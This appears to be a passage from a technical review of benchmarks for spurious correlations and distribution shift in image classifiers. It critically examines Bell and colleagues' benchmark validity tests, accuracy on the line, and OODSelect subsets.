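Rammohan and colleagues used the construction to make a new dataset, MetaShift Animals. It has eight classes, each tested only in contexts absent from its training pictures. A classifier built on the largest DINOv2 model got 90.6% of the test pictures right overall and 75.9% in its worst class. That class may be the hardest animal to recognise in any context, so measuring the effect of the new contexts would also require each class's accuracy in familiar contexts.

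Their own method removes much of the background by using a small network to find the parts of a picture that get most of the network's attention, then cropping around them and classifying the crops. With the smallest DINOv2 model, cropping raised worst-group accuracy on cats and dogs from 56.0% to 68.3%, and worst-class accuracy on MetaShift Animals from 63.2% to 67.0%. Part of the gain may come from enlarging the animal. When the largest model classified the crops, its score barely changed on cats and dogs and fell from 75.9% to 70.8% on MetaShift Animals. The crops may have cut off parts of the animals, or the surroundings may have helped the larger model classify them.

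## Whether the benchmarks agree, and what they validly measure

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only a network's last layer on balanced data, came first on Waterbirds but second to last on NICO++ in a large comparison of mitigation methods. Bell and colleagues noticed this when they reanalysed the comparison's published results. Across all the methods, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds correlated negatively with that on NICO++, and only mildly with that on CelebA. The choice of benchmark may therefore change which method a developer picks when going by benchmark score.

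### The comparison behind the finding

The results come from SubpopBench, a collection of code and datasets introduced in *Change is Hard*. It compares 20 training methods (Bell and colleagues count 22) on 12 datasets of photographs, chest X-rays and text, using more than 10,000 trained networks. It tries each method with 16 random combinations of settings, then does three full training runs with the combination that has the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data.

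*Change is Hard* distinguishes four ways in which training and test data can differ:

- Spurious correlation: a context predicts the class in training but not in the test.
- Attribute imbalance: some contexts are much rarer than others in training.
- Class imbalance: some classes are much rarer than others in training.
- Attribute generalisation: some contexts in the test never occur in training.

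*Change is Hard* finds a spurious correlation in only four of the datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift's cats and dogs, and a set of chest X-rays. NICO++ has the other three kinds of shift, and ImageNet-9 has only unfamiliar contexts.

The benchmarks disagree partly because they test different kinds of shift. The methods in *Change is Hard* helped with some kinds and not with others, so a method can do badly on NICO++ and still be good at what Waterbirds tests. Some groups in NICO++ have no training images, so a method that balances the groups can't help with those.

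Chance may also explain some of the disagreement. Bell and colleagues rule out that one dataset was so easy that it couldn't separate the methods, because the scores had similar standard deviations on both (6.2 points on Waterbirds and 5.8 on NICO++). But noise can also spread scores out. In their own runs on NICO++, three methods scored 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78%, which match 15, 16 and 17 correct answers out of 45. A score based on 45 answers has a standard error of about 7 points, more than the whole spread between these methods. The differences between methods are somewhat more reliable than that standard error suggests, because all the methods were tested on the same pictures.

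Noise usually pushes a correlation towards zero, but with about 20 methods, two unrelated sets of scores can easily have a correlation of −0.4. It is safer to conclude that scores on Waterbirds do little to predict scores on NICO++ than that the two benchmarks rank methods in opposite orders. Bell and colleagues found similar disagreement in published results from WILDS, another collection of datasets with shifts between training and test.

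Even on a single dataset, the best method can change from one study to the next. When Bell and colleagues ran the methods on Waterbirds themselves, LISA rather than DFR came first, with 87.0%.

### Three tests of a benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose three properties that a benchmark needs if it is to rank mitigation methods.

The first requirement is that a network trained in the ordinary way (empirical risk minimization, or ERM) is more accurate on some groups than on others. If it is equally accurate on every group, a mitigation method has no worst group to improve. The measure is the standard deviation of the network's accuracy across groups.

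A benchmark must also give different methods different scores, which they measure by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.

A valid benchmark should rank methods in much the same order as similar benchmarks do, and in a different order from dissimilar ones. Psychologists call agreement between similar measures convergent validity, and use it to check whether two questionnaires measure the same trait.

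This last test needs a definition of "similar". Bell and colleagues compare benchmarks by how much of their difficulty comes from the spurious cue. They train one network by ERM and another with reweighting, which gives pictures from small groups more weight. Both networks then predict the labels in the worst group of the test set:

K = log [ P(true labels | reweighted network) / P(true labels | ERM network) ]

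K is high when the worst group becomes much easier once training stops rewarding the cue, and near zero when reweighting makes little difference.

The size of K depends on whether it is a total over the group or an average per picture, and on the base of the logarithm, but the paper specifies neither. K is probably an average per picture. If Waterbirds' K of 1.32 were a total over the hundreds of pictures in its worst group, the two networks would hardly differ on any one of them, which is implausible for a dataset where reweighting helps so much. With natural logarithms, a K of 1.32 means that the reweighted network typically gives the true label about 3.7 times as much probability as the ERM network, for example 0.75 instead of 0.20. With base-10 logarithms, the ratio would be about 21, but the order of the benchmarks would be the same.

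K changed in the directions it should when Bell and colleagues altered the datasets. It rose when they made the background match the label more often in Waterbirds or added noise to the birds, and it fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. Mutual information, a standard measure of how well one variable predicts another, can't detect the effect of noise because it uses only the labels, not the pictures. K hardly changed when they used group DRO instead of reweighting (r = 0.97 between the two versions).

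### What the tests found

The table leaves out NICO++, which has the lowest K, −0.47. The last column shows how much the correlation with another benchmark's scores falls for each unit of difference in K, so a higher number is better. Bell and colleagues made two of the image datasets, Citybirds and Animals vs. Plants. Citybirds is a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds. Animals vs. Plants divides its pictures by continent, which a network can hardly recognise, so it has no usable spurious cue. CivilComments and MultiNLI are text datasets.

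| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups, ERM | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
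| ImageNet-9 | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-9 fails all three tests, and that MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only the last. They add that MultiNLI's creators never meant it as a test of spurious cues. CelebA passes, but they argue that researchers should stop using it as a benchmark because its gender labels are annotators' guesses and could reinforce harmful views.

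The tests have no stated cut-offs, which makes some of these verdicts look arbitrary. Animals vs. Plants passes the test of telling methods apart with a spread of 2.96 points, while ImageNet-9 fails it with 2.16. The spread for Citybirds is twice that for Waterbirds, although both have the same birds and group sizes, so differences of less than a point are weak evidence.

Animals vs. Plants also shows that the first two tests can detect something other than a spurious cue, because it passes both despite having no cue worth using. Groups can differ in accuracy simply because one contains harder pictures, and the counter photographs in CounterAnimal may be harder.

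The evidence for convergent validity is thin. Each number in the last column is the slope of a line through about nine points, one for each of the other benchmarks. Waterbirds and Citybirds have the highest scores, but the points for each include a near-copy of that benchmark with the same K, which could raise both slopes.

The text datasets cause another problem. Bell and colleagues say that K can't be compared between different types of network, but they used a ResNet-50 for images and BERT, a language model, for text. CivilComments has only one other text dataset to compare with, so its slope must depend on comparisons with image datasets.

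K depends on both the dataset and the network, and the K of 1.32 for Waterbirds applies to a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. If DINOv2's features are unaffected by the planted cue, as Dhimoila and colleagues suggest, K for DINOv2 on Waterbirds should be close to zero.

All three tests also depend on group labels. When Bell and colleagues switched some of the labels at random, K became worse at detecting the cue. Even accurate labels can be incomplete. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations*, a 2021 workshop paper, reports that the labels in standard benchmarks don't fully capture the spurious correlations in the data.

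Ranking by worst-case precision instead of worst-group accuracy could also favour different methods. *Change is Hard* found a trade-off between the two metrics. Precision is the share of the pictures given a label that really belong to that class. A network that labels more birds "waterbird" will correctly label more of the waterbirds on land, but more of its "waterbird" labels will be wrong.

### Why ImageNet-9 fails

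The conclusion about ImageNet-9 applies to ranking mitigation methods, not to whether the background gap shows how much a trained classifier relies on backgrounds.

SubpopBench has no background labels for ImageNet-9, so it treats each of the nine classes as a group. A low spread across these groups shows that the ERM network is about equally accurate on classes such as dogs, birds and fish, but not whether it is less accurate when the background doesn't suit the class.

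K was also almost bound to be zero. SubpopBench's version has 183,006 training pictures, or exactly 20,334 per class if the classes are equal in size, as they are in the smaller version of ImageNet-9. Reweighting equal groups gives every picture the same weight, so it is the same as ERM. If the classes are equal, the K of −0.01 is the difference between two runs of the same training method.

Bell and colleagues are still right that this version is a poor way to rank mitigation methods, because methods that need background labels have none to use and all the scores end up close together. But the background gap can be measured without group labels in training, and a network could have a large gap even if unsuitable backgrounds hurt all nine classes equally.

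Benchmarks for trained classifiers agree about some models but not others. Adversarially trained ResNets did badly on RIVAL10, Spurious ImageNet and the spuriosity rankings. CLIP did well on the spuriosity rankings but badly on RIVAL10 and CounterAnimal.

### Choosing a method from the closest benchmark

Bell and colleagues advise anyone with a new dataset to calculate its K, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that does best there. They tested this by treating each dataset in turn as the new one. The table compares the result with simply using group DRO, which has the best average over all benchmarks, or ReSample, which has the best average over the valid ones. ReSample shows the network pictures from rare groups more often. Dollar Street is a set of photographs of household objects from different parts of the world.

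| New dataset | Closest benchmark and its best method | Worst-group accuracy of that method | Group DRO | ReSample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CheXpert: CBLoss | 87.41% | 87.22% | 85.37% |
| CheXpert | Citybirds: ReWeight | 73.95% | 71.82% | 74.21% |
| Citybirds | Waterbirds: LISA | 88.52% | 89.46% | 88.16% |
| Coloured MNIST | Waterbirds: LISA | 71.09% | 70.83% | 70.99% |
| MetaShift | Coloured MNIST: LISA | 72.31% | 75.90% | 80.00% |
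| NICO++ | MetaShift: ReSample | 35.56% | 33.33% | 35.56% |
| Waterbirds | Citybirds: ReWeight | 86.68% | 84.79% | 85.57% |
| Dollar Street | NICO++: Focal | 59.25% | 58.65% | 58.81% |

The closest benchmark gave the best result on five of the eight datasets, but this is weak support for the advice. One of the five is a tie on NICO++, where both approaches chose ReSample. Another is Waterbirds, whose closest benchmark is a copy of itself. A developer with a new dataset won't have a copy of it with known results. On the other three, the leads over the next-best choice were 0.10, 0.19 and 0.44 points.

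On average over the eight datasets, the recommended method scored 71.8% and ReSample 72.3%. The recommended method scored 7.7 points lower than ReSample on MetaShift, but half a point higher on average over the other seven datasets. The MetaShift scores are consistent with a worst group of 65 pictures; if so, 7.7 points is about five pictures. The results are too close, and the datasets too few, to show whether following the recommendation is better than always using ReSample.

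The closest benchmark also isn't always close. CelebA's K differs from that of its match, CheXpert, by more than one unit. MetaShift's K is 0.62 from Coloured MNIST's and 0.65 from NICO++'s, so a tiny change in K would have changed the recommendation.

Leaving invalid benchmarks out of the average has better support. ReSample beat group DRO on six of nine datasets, though often by a small margin. Four methods did consistently well across the benchmarks: ReSample, ReWeight, group DRO and CRT, which retrains the final layer on balanced data. A developer with no better information could reasonably start with one of these.

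K may be more useful for deciding whether to use a mitigation method at all. Networks do worse on photographs from non-Western regions, but Dollar Street has a low K. Bell and colleagues therefore question whether methods designed for spurious cues are the right way to reduce that bias.

### When better ordinary accuracy predicts better shifted accuracy

Another criticism concerns benchmarks whose test data come from a different source than the training data, such as new camera-trap sites. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a collection of seven such datasets, and used it to compare training methods. Carefully tuned ERM did as well as the best specialised methods. Other researchers found that networks with higher accuracy on familiar data usually have higher accuracy on the shifted data too, a pattern they called accuracy on the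 line.

Both results are surprising if the networks rely on cues that fail in the new setting. Such cues should hurt ERM most, and a network that relies on them should gain accuracy on familiar data and lose it on shifted data. One explanation is that harmful cues are rare. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue instead that the benchmarks don't test for them.

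A common definition of accuracy on the line, from a 2021 study by Miller and others, requires that for every network

|Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) − a × Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy)| ≤ ε

where a and ε are constants for the benchmark and ε is small. The function Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. If a is 2 and ε is 0, a network with 97.7% accuracy on familiar data gets 84% on shifted data, and one with 84% gets 69%. If a is negative, the networks that do best on familiar data do worst on shifted data.

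If a benchmark's shift is too mild, it can rank a network that relies on a spurious cue above one that ignores it. Suppose network A ignores backgrounds and is right 85% of the time whatever the background. Network B uses them, and is right 98% of the time when the background suits the object and 50% of the time when it doesn't. In training, backgrounds suit their objects 95% of the time, so B scores 95.6% on similar pictures. If that share drops to 80% in the shifted test, B scores 88.4% and still beats A. A scores higher only if the share drops below about 73%.

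Salaudeen and colleagues call a benchmark misspecified if it shows accuracy on the line, meaning that models with higher accuracy on the original distribution also tend to have higher accuracy on the shifted one. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading distribution-shift benchmarks they audited showed accuracy on the line. Lynch and colleagues had made a similar point about a satellite image dataset in WILDS. Some labels are correlated with world regions in its training data, but its test images differ mainly in being several years newer, so the correlation doesn't reverse.

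One version of Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label, reverses the link between colour and label in some of its data. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) describes three sources of data in which the strength of the link is +90%, +80% and −90%, with the minus sign meaning that the colours have switched labels. The standard methods did well on the first two and poorly on the last. Adding a source at +70% didn't help much, but adding one at −80% brought the worst result much closer to the typical one, because the networks could now learn from data in which the colours were switched.

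Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a set of lung X-rays in which many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A network that relies on the tube will miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. A test at another hospital where most of these patients also have tubes would not reveal the problem. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for real-world events, such as a pandemic, that change these correlations.

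### Two limits of the argument

Accuracy on the line is a reason not to rank networks by shifted accuracy alone, but the pictures can still be useful for studying spurious cues. The five ImageNet-trained networks in Xiao and colleagues' table rank in the same order on ImageNet-9's Original pictures as on Mixed-Rand, where the background is unrelated to the class. The more accurate networks were better at recognising objects, and that outweighed any differences in how much they relied on backgrounds. Mixed-Rand accuracy is therefore a poor way to find the network that relies on backgrounds least. Comparing each network's accuracy on the same objects with suitable and random backgrounds still shows how much it relies on the background.

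The absence of the pattern is also inconclusive. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that wrong labels and irrelevant features together can be enough to turn the correlation negative. On Coloured MNIST, the correlation was positive when few training labels were wrong and negative when many were. On satellite images with wrong labels, it was negative when the networks trained long enough to fit every label and positive when training stopped early. The same benchmark can therefore pass or fail Salaudeen and colleagues' criterion depending on how researchers train the networks.

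### Conflicts hidden in an average

A follow-up makes the criterion less absolute. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for parts of a shifted test set where the usual pattern reverses. Their method, OODSelect, trains hundreds or thousands of networks and records which test pictures each one gets right. It then searches for a subset of a given size that minimizes the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the subset.

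They tried this on the camera-trap pictures that Beery and colleagues collected, training on three sites and testing on a fourth. The correlation was 0.89 across all the test pictures, but −0.77 on a selected subset of about 1,000, or 16% of them. The subset includes infrared pictures and partly hidden bobcats. Many of the pictures left out resemble the training data, such as daylight pictures with a bobcat in the middle of the frame.

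The table shows the largest subset in each dataset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Shifted test pictures | Subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new source | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Tumour slides, one new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Photographs from a new collection (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour slides, another new hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
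| Camera traps at a new site | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches, after training on other styles (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

A search for negative correlations tends to find some by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by measuring the correlations on networks not used in the search. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified pictures had a correlation near zero, so the selected pictures are not simply the hardest ones.

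Wrong labels could still explain some of the effect. If a picture of a bobcat is labeled "coyote", a good network will usually predict "bobcat" and be marked wrong, while a weak one will sometimes predict "coyote" and be marked right. Three-quarters of the X-rays probably aren't mislabeled, but wrong labels are harder to rule out for the small subset of sketches.

The selection also doesn't show which cue the networks relied on. Salaudeen and colleagues mention daylight as a possible cue in the camera-trap pictures, but infrared pictures also differ from daylight ones in colour and detail. Showing that the networks relied on daylight would require pictures of the same animal in different light.

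The results show that a benchmark can have accuracy on the line overall and still contain many pictures on which better networks do worse. Researchers may be able to keep such a benchmark if they report results for those pictures separately.

### How strong the cue has to be

If a benchmark has only a weak cue, mitigation methods have little to correct. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) planted cues of different strengths in medical data and found that these methods clearly beat ERM only when the correlation was extreme. In those cases, ERM did worse than chance on test data with the cue reversed. The mitigation methods did better but were still far less accurate than a network trained on data without the planted cue.

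*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for why results differ between benchmarks. Coloured MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds have simple cues whose relation to the label changes sharply, which gives methods that use group labels a clear signal. The shifts in DomainBed's datasets tend to be subtle and involve many features at once, which makes a spurious cue harder to isolate.

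The same paper measures the effect of training set size on Coloured MNIST. With 500 training images, ERM scored 69.0%, the better of two mitigation methods 74.5%, and a network that saw only grey digits 82.0%. With 2,000, the scores were 90.0%, 91.5% and 93.0%. Quadrupling the training data reduced the mitigation method's lead over ERM from 5.5 points to 1.5, so how clearly the benchmark separates methods can depend on training set size.
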